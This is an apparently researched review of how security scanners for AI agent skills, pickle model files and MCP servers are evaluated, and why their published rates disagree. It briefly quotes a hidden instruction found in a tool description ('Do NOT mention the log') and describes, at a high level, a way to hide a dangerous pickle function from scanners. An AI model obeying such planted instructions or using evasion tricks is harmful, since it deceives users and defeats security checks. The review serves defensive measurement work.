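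The company's counts are inconsistent. It gives totals of 36, 8 and 19 findings for the three scanners, or 63 in all. But if 42 findings came from only one scanner, 14 from two and 3 from all three, the totals should add up to 79. The numbers may come from different runs. If the scanner with several agents did return only eight findings, all three scanners could have agreed on at most eight of the 59 distinct findings, or 14%.

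Requiring all three scanners to agree is also a strict test. The two clearest real flaws in the results, both access control problems, count as disagreements because the simple scanner didn't find them and the other two did. Years of earlier security testing had probably also removed many of the application's obvious flaws, which every scanner would catch.

The company uses the result to argue for monitoring applications while they run, which is part of its business. This commercial interest is a reason to test the general claim on more than one application before repeating it, but not to reject the counts.

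### An audit with human labels

*After the Party* asked people to judge ClawHub skills. In June 2026, 61,990 skills had a clear result from each of three scanners (VirusTotal, a static scanner and one based on a language model). The scanners disagreed about 23,702 of those skills (38%).

The registry's public archive was withdrawn during the study, which made it harder to verify the exact files of each skill. The researchers could still do so for 276 skills, and they drew their audit sample of 180 from these. At least one scanner had flagged 80 of the sampled skills, and none had flagged the other 100. Two people with software security experience labelled every skill in the sample without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 deserved a flag.

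To calculate the scanners' error rates, the researchers gave each sampled skill a weight equal to the number of pool skills it represented.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.40% | 61.06% | 81.28% |
| Static scanner | 74.84% | 21.67% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 50.74% | 25.11% | 84.54% |

Even the most sensitive scanner missed nearly two-fifths of the skills the reviewers would have flagged. Not every miss is an error, because the reviewers flagged any definite concern that a person should look at, including risks to privacy or money, while VirusTotal looks mainly for malware. VirusTotal's sensitivity to malware alone could be much higher than 25%.

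These rates also can't describe the whole registry. A specificity of 84.54% means that VirusTotal flags 15.46% of the skills that reviewers would not flag, and it flags 25.11% of those they would. Any mixture of the two groups should therefore have a flag rate between about 15% and 25%, but VirusTotal flagged only about 7.7% of listings. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives an impossible prevalence of −81%. Sampling error in the specificity doesn't explain the discrepancy, because even the top of its 95% interval, 87.72%, implies a flag rate of at least 12%.

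This is probably because the pool was unusual. It contained only skills that the researchers had archived by 20 March and whose latest version had not changed since. These made up less than 0.5% of the 61,990. The published error rates imply that VirusTotal flagged about 19% of this pool, two and a half times the share it flagged in the registry.

The mismatch is much less visible for the language model scanner, which flagged about 35% of both the pool and the registry. Correcting its registry rate for errors gives a believable 39%. But the error rates used in that correction come from the same 276 skills, so a believable result is not much evidence that those rates apply elsewhere. Similarly, the estimate that 24.16% of unflagged skills deserved a flag is weighted to represent the pool, not the whole registry.

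### How loading a model can run code

Much of the disagreement over model files arises because scanners differ on whether to flag files that could run code or only those that do something malicious.

A pickle file holds instructions that Python follows to rebuild a saved object. Some instructions import a Python function by name, and others call it with values stored in the file. In an ordinary model file, they might call a function that rebuilds the model's weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands. Python then runs the attacker's command while loading the file, before anyone uses the model.

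Safer formats such as Safetensors store only the weights, but pickle is still common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures don't show that pickle use fell by that much, because the second excludes repositories created before July 2025.

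Many harmless models import functions that an attacker could also use. One such function is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object and is needed to rebuild some image recognition models. A language model from the flair library, with more than a million downloads, received a warning on Hugging Face about suspicious imports. Kellas and colleagues read the file's operations and the library's source code and concluded that the model was benign.

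When a scanner flags a file that could run code but is not malicious, the warning is correct if it means "this file could run code" and a false alarm if it means "this file is malicious". Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. A study that counts warnings that a file could run code mostly measures how many models use a risky format.

### Perfect accuracy on half the files

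*Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a missing verdict can hide. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a set of test files and ran three open-source scanners on them. After grouping renamed copies together, they had 70 malicious cases, 65 benign ones and 10 damaged files that they did not label.

| Scanner | Malicious, flagged | Malicious, no verdict | Benign, flagged | Benign, cleared | Benign, no verdict |
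|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

ModelScan reached a decision on 67 of the 135 labelled cases and was right every time, so its precision and recall were both 100%. But it reached no decision on 48 of the 70 malicious cases. How well it performed depends on what happens to the files without a verdict:

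| Treatment of undecided cases | Malicious cases caught | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22 of 22 (100%) | 0 of 45 (0%) |
| Treat them as clean | 22 of 70 (31%) | 0 of 65 (0%) |
| Treat them as flagged | 70 of 70 (100%) | 20 of 65 (31%) |

The second row shows the results for users who load any file that ModelScan doesn't flag. The third row shows the results for users who refuse every file that ModelScan can't clear. In this test, refusing those files worked better than using ModelAudit, which also caught all 70 malicious cases but flagged 92% of the benign ones. A study that reports only the first row leaves out the results for both groups of users.

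Fickling flagged all 110 cases on which it gave a verdict, so its flags did not distinguish malicious files from benign ones in this set. The false alarms from Fickling and ModelAudit were on harmless files that rebuild themselves with custom code. Lan and colleagues labelled the files by whether they were malicious, but acknowledge that a cautious user might still want these warnings.

The exact rates probably don't apply to real models, because the researchers constructed every file and made about half of them malicious. It is unclear why ModelScan failed to finish so often, but the time limit of 60 seconds per file was probably not the main reason, since 95% of its runs ended within about 16 seconds.

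### Misses in other benchmarks

Two other benchmarks tested ModelScan on files that included real models from Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues used 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones, some of them synthetic. Qin and colleagues reused nearly all of these and added others, for a total of 959 benign models and 92 malicious ones.

| Benchmark | Malicious cases | Missed | No verdict | Miss rate among decided cases | Miss rate if no verdict counts as a miss |
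|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 84 | 9 | Not separated | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Qin and colleagues | 92 | 7 | 9 | 8.4% | 17.4% |
| Lan and colleagues | 70 | 0 | 48 | 0% | 68.6% |

Including missing verdicts in the miss rates reverses the published order of the benchmarks. In the second row, seven misses give the published rate of 8.4% only if ModelScan gave a verdict on 83 of the 92 cases, which leaves nine undecided.

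False alarms are also reported inconsistently. In the results table from Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan wrongly flags 16 of the 252 benign models (6.3%), but elsewhere the paper states that ModelScan produced no false positives. The table is more likely to be right, because its counts add up to 252. Qin and colleagues also found a mislabelled file, which they removed from the malicious group after an inspection and a sandbox run showed that it was harmless.

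Qin and colleagues also tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses. It missed none of the malicious files it scanned, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the benign ones. It could not scan at least seven of the malicious files, so its miss rate over all the malicious files is at least 7.6%.

The scanner DITTO follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then asks a language model whether the behaviour looks malicious. On average over three runs on a benchmark built by its own developers, it scanned every file, missed no malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. Tests on other files would be useful.

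DITTO's results depended on which language model it used. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were demonstrations that run a command without doing real damage, such as one that prints a message. Whether they count as misses again depends on whether a file is malicious if it merely runs code or only if it causes harm.

Restricted loaders avoid part of this problem by limiting what a file can do instead of judging whether it is malicious. Kellas and colleagues' loader, PickleBall, analyses the source code of the library that made a model to work out which functions a normal model needs, and blocks everything else. It stopped all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's built-in restricted loader. When a benign model is blocked, the user sees an error instead of a warning that they can ignore.

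### Hugging Face's labels

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and combines the results into one label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) found that this label is the most severe one that any scanner gives. Adding a scanner can therefore raise the share of flagged files but never lower it. Hugging Face began to show VirusTotal results in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025), so a change in label counts around that date might not reflect any change in the models.

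Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's pickle scan results for 10,125 files from popular repositories:

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 57.7% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 29.6% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 1,266 | 12.5% |

Among files with a result, 0.2% are flagged if only "unsafe" counts and 34% if "caution" counts too. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them benign, although ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling had each also flagged all 21.

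The "unsafe" label may sometimes be correct elsewhere on Hugging Face, because the sample included only repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Malicious models may rarely become that popular or stay online for long.

Of the 1,266 files without a result, 685 were pickle files, 580 were not, and one was inaccessible. The researchers found nothing malicious in the 685, but a user could not tell that from the site. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no badge may be waiting for a scan or being scanned, or its scan may have failed.

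A platform can also report a file as safe when no scanner has given a verdict. Digregorio and colleagues found that Hugging Face gave the label "Safe" to files in a format that none of its scanners supported. A count of "safe" files therefore combines files that a scanner cleared with some that no scanner could assess.

### Totals from scanning companies

Security companies also publish totals from their scans of Hugging Face. By April 2025, Protect AI, which makes ModelScan, had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

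The issues average nearly seven per affected model. The share of models affected is 3.7% if each repository counts as one model and 1.2% if each version does. Both figures include anything the scanner flagged as suspicious, so neither is a rate of malicious models.

JFrog, another security company whose scanner runs on Hugging Face, announced that its method removes more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce there. It also reported 25 malicious models that it called "zero-day", meaning previously unknown. The company's explanation is plausible. Its scanner extracts a model's code and analyses what the code does, while simpler scanners only check whether a model runs code on loading.

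But the 96% figure doesn't measure the scanner's precision, which also depends on the initial number of false positives and how many real threats the scanner found. If other scanners had produced 10,000 false positives, up to 400 would remain, far more than the 25 malicious models. The figure doesn't measure the miss rate either, since a scanner that never flagged anything would remove 100% of false positives. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* is more careful about labels, and warns that some models marked "Dangerous" are harmless and that some malicious models aren't marked.

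## Whether a measurement can be repeated

Vendors' totals are hard to assess partly because outsiders usually can't run the same measurement again. Many academic figures have the same problem. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, distinguishes three ways of repeating a study:

| Term | Who does the work | With what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
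| Repeatability | The same team | The same set-up | Researchers run their scanner twice on the same files |
| Reproducibility | Another team | The original materials | Outsiders run the published scanner on the published files |
| Replicability | Another team | New materials | Outsiders build their own scanner or collect their own servers |

The ACM swapped the last two terms in 2020, so some older papers use them the other way round.

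To repeat a scan exactly, a team needs a frozen copy of the code and the version numbers of the scanner and its rules. If the scanner uses a language model, the team also needs the prompts and the exact model version. To redraw the same random sample, it needs the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. To recompute a corrected rate, it needs the reviewers' labels. A replication can do without most of these, but if its rate is different, it may be unclear whether the software, the scanner or the labels caused the difference.

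*Agent Smith in Action* records much of what a second team would need to repeat its measurements, including the versions of the scanners it compares, the seed for its sample of 100 servers, and the model and prompt version used in each model call. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerability scanners, identifies its prompt by a hash, so anyone can check that they have the same text. Recording only the scanner's version may not be enough. DITTO, the pickle scanner that Qin and colleagues built, takes its list of harmless functions from the installed version of PyTorch, so updating PyTorch can change how DITTO treats a file.

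### Software that changes under a fixed name

A server's name doesn't reliably identify what a study scanned, because the server can change while its name stays the same. *Same Name, Different Server* compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry that had published more than one version. Judged by the fields that the registry keeps for each version (the description, the packages to install and the address of any remote server), 51.1% of the servers had changed. The study counts a change as silent if the identifiers stay the same while the description or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change.

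Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. A team that downloads a server the day after another team may therefore get a different version.

Many of the silent changes may be trivial, because about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had an edited description, and the study counts any edit, however small. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host. The author thinks most of these moves were routine, but a second scan would contact a different machine under the same name. The registry doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so the comparison can't detect changes to them.

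Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. So if a second team leaves out every server that has changed since the first study, it will probably report a lower rate, even with an identical scanner.

### Sources that disappear

Recording the exact version of the code solves this problem only while the code remains available. In the same census, 2,548 of the 17,190 servers with a usable GitHub address (15%) pointed to a repository that no longer existed or could not be reached. The surveys of live hosts found that servers on the public internet can disappear even faster.

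*After the Party* lost two sources during the study. The public repository of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June 2026, and the registry stopped providing the text of users' comments. The researchers had kept a copy of the repository from 20 March. However, their June crawl of the registry used the same storage as their March crawl and overwrote most of its records, so they had to reconstruct the March population from the repository copy and the creation dates in the June data.

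The study now links each number to a dated, frozen dataset, and a separate program recomputed the results from the inputs. The replication package lists a hash for every input file. Outsiders can use these hashes to check that they have the right files, but not to recover files that are no longer available.

### Language models that give different answers

A rule-based scanner should give the same results every time it scans the same files. A language model often doesn't, because it normally chooses each word partly at random. When the model also chooses which files to read and which tools to run, one different choice can change the rest of the scan.

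*Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers who rescanned unchanged code with the same model and received a different number of findings than before. It explains this with an upper bound on the probability that two scans match at every step. If a scan involves L random choices, and each has a probability of at most k of coming out the same way again, the bound is kᴸ. For 200 choices at 99% each, that is 13%. Two scans can make different choices and still produce the same report, so reports may agree more often than this.

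Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from how the provider's computers round numbers and group requests, which users can't control.

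*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports the most detailed test of a vulnerability scanner. It scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini. In each run, fixed rules selected the same 8,115 places in the code, and the model then judged whether each was vulnerable. The number of findings was fairly stable, at 125 to 147 per run, but only 56 of the 243 different findings appeared in all ten runs.

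The reported number therefore depends on how a study combines its runs. It is 243 if the study counts findings from any run, about 134 if it averages the runs, and 56 if it counts only findings that appear in every run. The choice of model mattered even more. On the same 8,115 places, one run with GPT-5.5 produced 127 findings and one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced eight.

Repeated runs found more flaws but still missed most of them. Developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, but the fixed rules passed only five of them to the model. A typical run reported one of the five, and all ten runs together reported four. Repeating the model's part of the scan could not have found the 16 vulnerabilities that the rules didn't pass on.

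Other studies repeated scans on different code. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript applications. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) ran 24 combinations of model and software on one production codebase. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) measured how often a model reached the same security verdict for each of 26 prompts.

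| Study | Identical runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The History Is the Detector* | 10 | 23% of findings appeared in every run |
| Tal and colleagues, findings that match the reference | 5 | 85% appeared in every run |
| Tal and colleagues, other findings | 5 | 14% appeared in every run |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | 2 | Overlap of 35% to 83%, depending on the model |
| *Securing AI-Generated Code* | 10 | On average, 81% of runs gave the most common verdict |

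These percentages can't be used to rank the scanners, because they depend on how many times each scanner was run. If every finding independently has a 90% chance of appearing in each run, two runs will share about 82% of their combined findings, but ten runs will share only about 35%.

The scoring also explains part of the contrast between the two results from Tal and colleagues. A model's finding matched a reference finding if it had the right type of flaw, even in the wrong file. Other findings counted as the same only if the type, file and line all agreed. So if the reported line number changed by one between runs, the finding could count as a stable match in the first group but as two different findings in the second.

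Tal and colleagues work for the security company Snyk, and the reference findings came from its static scanner, Snyk Code. The scanner scored 100% because the benchmark compared it with its own output, and the researchers acknowledge that this score does not measure accuracy. Two cases show that repeatability is poor evidence of accuracy. In one application, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection in code that only prints a database query and never runs it. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that the researchers think is probably real, but Snyk Code missed it every time.

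Measurements that rely on hosted models can also be hard to repeat because providers update and retire those models. *Agent Smith in Action* used Qwen3-coder and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and keep, but its main reasoning model was Grok-4-fast, which runs on the provider's computers. A later team may therefore be unable to repeat the central step, even with every prompt. Analysts tested only a small sample of the study's 27,123 findings in a sandbox.

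### Errors in the reference data

A second team may also reuse the first team's labels, including the wrong ones. Many vulnerability datasets label code as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but developers often make unrelated changes at the same time. *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that Croft and colleagues had earlier found that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in real-world datasets were accurate and that 17% to 99% of the entries were duplicates.

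*VulValidate* (2026) corrects three such datasets (BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul) by running the code and having experts review the results. Its released records include the automated decisions and the experts' verdicts, so outsiders can check the corrections.

Newer datasets of agent skills have similar problems. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked two collections of real skills that other researchers had labelled malicious. They counted a skill as malicious only if there was evidence that its author meant to harm the user.

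| Collection, without duplicates | Skills | Malicious | Benign | Risky or of unclear intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild | 157 | 95 | 34 | 28 |
| MalSkillBench-Wild | 193 | 148 | 19 | 26 |

About 31% of the labels changed. Half of those changes were to skills that Yang and colleagues judged risky or unclear, so they partly reflect a stricter definition rather than clear mistakes. The MalWild skills came from a survey of 98,380 skills. If that survey missed no malicious skills, the new labels would lower its rate of malicious skills from 0.16% to 0.10%. The second collection had 703 entries before duplicates were removed, so a scanner could have scored well on that version by recognising one frequently copied skill.

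### Reproducing known vulnerabilities

CVE records can be less reliable as reference data than they seem. Each describes a disclosed flaw, but often without the vulnerable code, the settings or a working attack. Fixes can also be hard to trace. *The History Is the Detector* looked for the code change that fixed each of 5,902 serious CVEs in open-source software and could verify it for only 2,710 (46%).

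AI agents can now do much of the work of rebuilding and attacking the software. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system that reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%). *FORGE* (2026) summarizes earlier work, including success rates of 87% on 15 CVEs and 13% on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that agents handled simple libraries well but consistently failed when a flaw required several connected services and a login. These results come from older models, and current ones would probably do better.

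*NICE* (2026) uses an agent to write a recipe that rebuilds the vulnerable software and tests the attack automatically. On average, an attempt cost only $0.73 and took 62 minutes. Another team can rerun a successful recipe without working out the set-up themselves.

It is harder to establish that an apparent success is real. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examined a published benchmark of 102 CVEs. In 58 of them, the test script named a different CVE from the folder that contained it. Chen then ran 30 cases that had produced a sign of success, such as a crash, on software in which the developers had fixed the flaw. The sign still appeared in 20 of them.

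One script was supposed to demonstrate a flaw in OpenSSL's handling of a malformed message, but it called an OpenSSL function directly with an empty value, which crashed the fixed version too. Anyone who checked only for a crash would have counted this as a successful reproduction. Chen's results are exploratory and come from a single benchmark, but they are a good reason to distrust reproduction rates measured without testing the fixed version.

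### What researchers and companies release

Chen also checked whether papers on AI-driven vulnerability testing had usable materials. Of 104 papers, 59 (57%) had publicly available code or data. Chen tried to run the materials from 18 of these, and ten worked as published. If those 18 are typical, about a third of the 104 papers have materials that run without repairs. Two other sets of materials were on temporary sites for anonymous peer review and expired between Chen's first check and the download attempt.

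*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) cites lower figures from earlier reviews. In one, only 14 of 55 studies of vulnerability detection with deep learning had public materials. In a wider review, 18 of 85 software engineering studies that used language models provided materials, and five of those 18 had materials that were complete and ran. Practice may have improved since, but the reviews covered different fields and used different criteria.

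Researchers who use language models can also publish the models' answers. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) publishes them along with its code and data. This lets outsiders recompute every statistic even after the provider has retired the model, though they can't check whether the model would give the same answers again.

Companies differ widely in how much outsiders can inspect. NVIDIA, Tencent and Cisco publish the source code of the skill scanners that Yang and colleagues tested. The three scanners on Skills.sh, from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket, run only as remote services, so the researchers left them out. If one of these three companies changes a rule, outsiders may see a new verdict without knowing why. Figures such as Orca Security's 81% also depend on private customer data, so others could not recompute them even if the company published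 its rules.

ClawHub's own rule-based scanner runs as a service, but its source code is public. Yang and colleagues rebuilt it from a fixed version of that code, and its results matched the published reports for all six skills they compared. With only six cases, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 39%.

The best argument for closed rules is that attackers can read open ones and alter a malicious file until it passes. Qin and colleagues studied open-source pickle scanners and found a way to hide a dangerous function behind a numeric code that the file redefines. ModelScan scanned their two demonstration files without flagging either. Companies also invest in their rules and may not want competitors to copy them.

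The same example supports openness, because researchers found the gap and could describe it to the people who maintain the scanners. Secrecy also offers limited protection if attackers can upload files and see the verdicts. The argument for secrecy applies mainly to malicious content. A developer who makes an honest mistake isn't trying to evade a scanner, so there is less reason to hide the rules for counting ordinary vulnerabilities.

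### Publishing results without naming targets

The case for withholding the names of vulnerable projects is stronger. A list of unfixed flaws helps attackers find targets, and the people at risk are often users who did not cause the flaws. Some of the data can itself be dangerous. The scanner in *Same Name, Different Server* found a few passwords and keys that appeared to be in use. The author reported them privately and removed them from the public data until the owners had dealt with them.

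That study also replaces each server's name with a salted hash, a code computed from the name and a secret value. If the hash used only the name, anyone could compute the hash of every name in the public registry and look for matches. The protection is partial because the study publishes the scanner's patterns. An attacker could run them on the registry and get a similar list, though this would take more effort and the list would include many false alarms.

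Galea Curmi and Wilde identify the software they scanned only by a codename, "Conduit", and publish totals and redacted prompts instead of the individual findings. The scanner they adapted is open source, so others can try a similar method on different code.

| Practice | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed identities | The arithmetic, such as rates and margins of error | Whether each finding is correct |
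| Codenamed target | Whether a similar method works on other software | Whether the reported findings exist |
| Delayed release | Each finding, once it is public and if the old version still exists | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Access on request | Potentially everything, for people the researchers approve | The evidence, for everyone else |

Delayed release eventually makes the most information public, but neglected projects may never fix their flaws, so those findings may never be released. A check limited to released findings would then cover mainly well-maintained software, where the scanner's precision may be different. Access on request lets a reviewer see the unfixed cases too, but only as long as the researchers keep the data and respond to requests.

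## Why published rates for MCP servers differ so widely

Published rates for MCP servers range from under 3% to nearly 97%. Three of them come from academic teams. The highest, 96.89%, comes from Chen and colleagues' study of their MCPZoo collection of servers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of servers contain general vulnerabilities. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) covers 67,057 registry entries and identifies 833 vulnerable servers.

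Most of the other rates come from companies that sell security products. Island's *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* covers 33,563 published builds, and Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that 49% of them produced at least one finding. Enkrypt AI's *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the share of servers with critical vulnerabilities as 33% in its title and 32% in its text. Equixly's *MCP Servers* (2025) reports command injection in 43% of the servers it tested, and Securin reports it in 70%. Endor Labs' *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) found that 82% of servers use sensitive APIs, programming interfaces for actions such as opening files.

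Oliveira and Fiser, researchers at the security company TrendAI, produced the estimate of 3.1% to 8.6%. TrendAI's follow-up, *Stars Don't Save You*, draws on the same scan but reports security issues on 60% of servers.

| Source and date | Rate | Population and unit | What it counts | Detector | Validation | Data release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | 96.89% | Servers in MCPZoo, which has 64,611 | Servers that scanners call risky | Existing scanners | Fewer than half of sampled alerts correct | Public query interface |
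| Plate and Compagna, 2025 | 82% | 10,663 GitHub repositories | Use of sensitive APIs | Repository analysis | Not applicable to a count of capabilities | None announced |
| Securin, undated | 70% | 2,518 repositories | Command injection | Scans of code, dependencies and containers | None described | None announced |
| TrendAI, 2026 | 60% | 9,695 servers | Any issue, including missing authentication | AI agent, from the earlier scan | No new review described | Anonymised examples |
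| Island, August 2026 | 49% | 33,563 builds | Any finding above "informational" | Pattern-matching rules | Not presented as confirmed | None announced |
| Equixly, March 2025 | 43% | Unstated number of popular servers | Command injection | "Security assessments" | None described | None announced |
| Enkrypt AI, October 2025 | 32% or 33% | "Top" 1,000 servers | At least one critical vulnerability | Four-part automated scanner | Claims no false critical findings | Reports on a few servers |
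| Hasan and colleagues, June 2025 | 7.2% | 583 repositories with ten or more stars | Mostly exposed credentials and weak access control | SonarQube, a rule-based scanner | None for individual findings | Dataset of servers |
| Oliveira and Fiser, undated | 3.1% to 8.6% | About 19,000 repositories | Exploitable flaws, without missing authentication | Three rounds of AI review | Manual review of 438 findings | A few repositories named |
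| Li and Gao, October 2025 | 2.7% | 31,058 registry entries | Flaws inside a tool's code | Semgrep's default rules | 37 of 41 servers correct | None announced |

*Same Name, Different Server* falls in the lower half, with 11.14% before correction and about 7.6% after it.

### How the commercial scanners work

Oliveira and Fiser give the fullest account of a commercial scan. An agent based on Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model and a stricter prompt kept just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. They confirmed 93 of those by hand, in 68 repositories. In more than half of the 438 cases, the agent had ignored the surrounding code. In another 17%, it had reported missing authentication despite instructions to leave that out.

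Island used rules that look for risky patterns, such as calls to a shell, and for suspicious text in tool descriptions. One published package contained the instruction "Do NOT mention the log. Completely invisible." Mitchell notes that 32 servers matched a pattern of fetching remote content and then executing it. A scan of the stored code can't determine what such a server will run.

Enkrypt AI says its scanner analyses a server's configuration, code, tools and network behaviour. It doesn't say whether these checks use fixed rules, language models or both. It claims 98% accuracy on critical vulnerabilities and no false positives among critical findings, but doesn't explain how it measured either. Its main example, a Kubernetes server by the developer feiskyer, has some outside support, because what appears to be the same server is on Oliveira and Fiser's list of repositories with exploitable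 flaws.

Securin counts flaws in the servers' own code together with published CVEs in their dependencies and container images. One of these CVEs, from 2010, concerns the GNU C Library, a basic component of Linux systems, and appears in 868 servers. It is weak evidence about the quality of a server's own code. Securin also gives 1,101 servers as 26.33% of the total, but 1,101 of 2,518 is 43.7%. It adds 973 servers vulnerable to token theft to 587 without basic authentication and concludes that 62% of servers have at least one of these problems, which is correct only if no server has both.

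Equixly doesn't state how many servers it tested or how. It reports command injection in 43% of them, unrestricted web requests in 30%, access to files outside the permitted folder in 22% and other problems in 5%. These figures add up to exactly 100%, which is unlikely for shares of servers because one server can have several flaws or none. They may instead be shares of all the flaws found, in which case the share of servers with command injection is unknown.

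### Aligning the unit

Three of the lower figures need some repair before their numerators and denominators match.

Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries but ran their code scanner only on those from four. The scanner extracted tools from 31,058 of those entries, and Li and Gao use this number as the denominator for their rates by registry. The 833 vulnerable servers are therefore 2.7% of the entries analysed. Dividing by all the entries collected would give 1.2%, but many of those were not analysed. Some entries point to the same repository, so there are fewer than 31,058 separate servers.

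Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers but scanned only the 583 with at least ten GitHub stars, and found vulnerabilities in 42 of them (7.2%). They also found tool poisoning in four of the 73 servers they scanned with a different tool (5.5%). The 95% interval for the tool poisoning rate runs from about 2% to 13%.

Oliveira and Fiser made a less obvious error. They confirmed 4.1% of a sample of findings and then multiplied this by the number of repositories, which gave about 770. The 4.1% applies to findings, so the calculation should start from the 15,000 findings that survived the second pass:

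1. 4.1% of 15,000 findings is about 610 exploitable flaws.
2. In the sample, the 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, or 0.73 repositories per flaw.
3. At that ratio, 610 flaws would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total.

This is an upper limit for the flaws the method can find. As more findings are checked, more of them will be in repositories already on the list, so the ratio should fall. If the Claude agent discarded 40% of the real flaws, the researchers' own pessimistic assumption, the limit rises to 3.9%. Neither limit includes flaws the Gemini agent never reported.

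These corrections bring a vendor's estimate (2.3% or less) close to an academic team's (2.7%), but they don't help reconcile the high figures. Chen and colleagues had already reduced 113,927 collected servers to 64,611 unique ones. Counting each server once could raise or lower Island's 49%, but calculating the new rate requires the number of servers behind the 33,563 builds and the number of builds for each.

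### Aligning the classes of flaw

The rates depend heavily on which findings are counted. TrendAI found issues on 5,832 of 9,695 servers (60%), but 3,573 of those had no problem except missing authentication. Without them, the rate falls to 23%. Island's results show a proportionally larger drop. About 36% of builds matched a rule that Island considers a priority for review, but only 7.8% matched a rule about running code or commands.

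Some published figures don't count flaws and should be excluded from the comparison. The 82% from Plate and Compagna is the share of servers that can open files. Any such server uses an interface that could allow path traversal if the developer is careless, but most of these servers may be safe. CloudTweaks (2026) attributes the same percentage to an Endor Labs survey of 2,614 servers and describes it as the share with file operations "prone to path traversal". Practical DevSecOps' *MCP Security Statistics 2026 Report* (2026) lists it under vulnerabilities, directly after Equixly's 43%.

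VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) flagged nearly 8% of servers as possibly built to do harm. *Exposed by Design* examines access control on running machines and reports that 91.8% of internet-facing servers lacked OAuth. PointGuard AI's *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers* gives 85% of servers a grade of C or below, which is the company's overall judgment rather than a count.

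Command injection is the best class for a direct comparison, because so many of the sources report it.

| Source | What it counts | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Securin | Command injection | 70% |
| Equixly | Command injection | 43%, if this is a share of servers |
| CloudTweaks, citing Endor Labs | Use of APIs related to command injection | 34% |
| Enkrypt AI | Command injection | 28% |
| Island | Rules about running code or commands | 7.8% of builds |
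| TrendAI | Command injection (476 issues on 9,695 servers) | At most 4.9% |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | Command injection | 1.06% before correction, 0.18% after |
| Hasan and colleagues | Command injection | None among the types reported |

Published rates differ widely even for a single class of flaw. Securin's rate is 66 times the uncorrected rate in *Same Name, Different Server*, although both are supposed to count the same error. Counting different flaws can therefore explain why one company publishes both 60% and 23%, but not why Securin, Enkrypt AI and Island report different rates for command injection.

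### Aligning the level of confirmation

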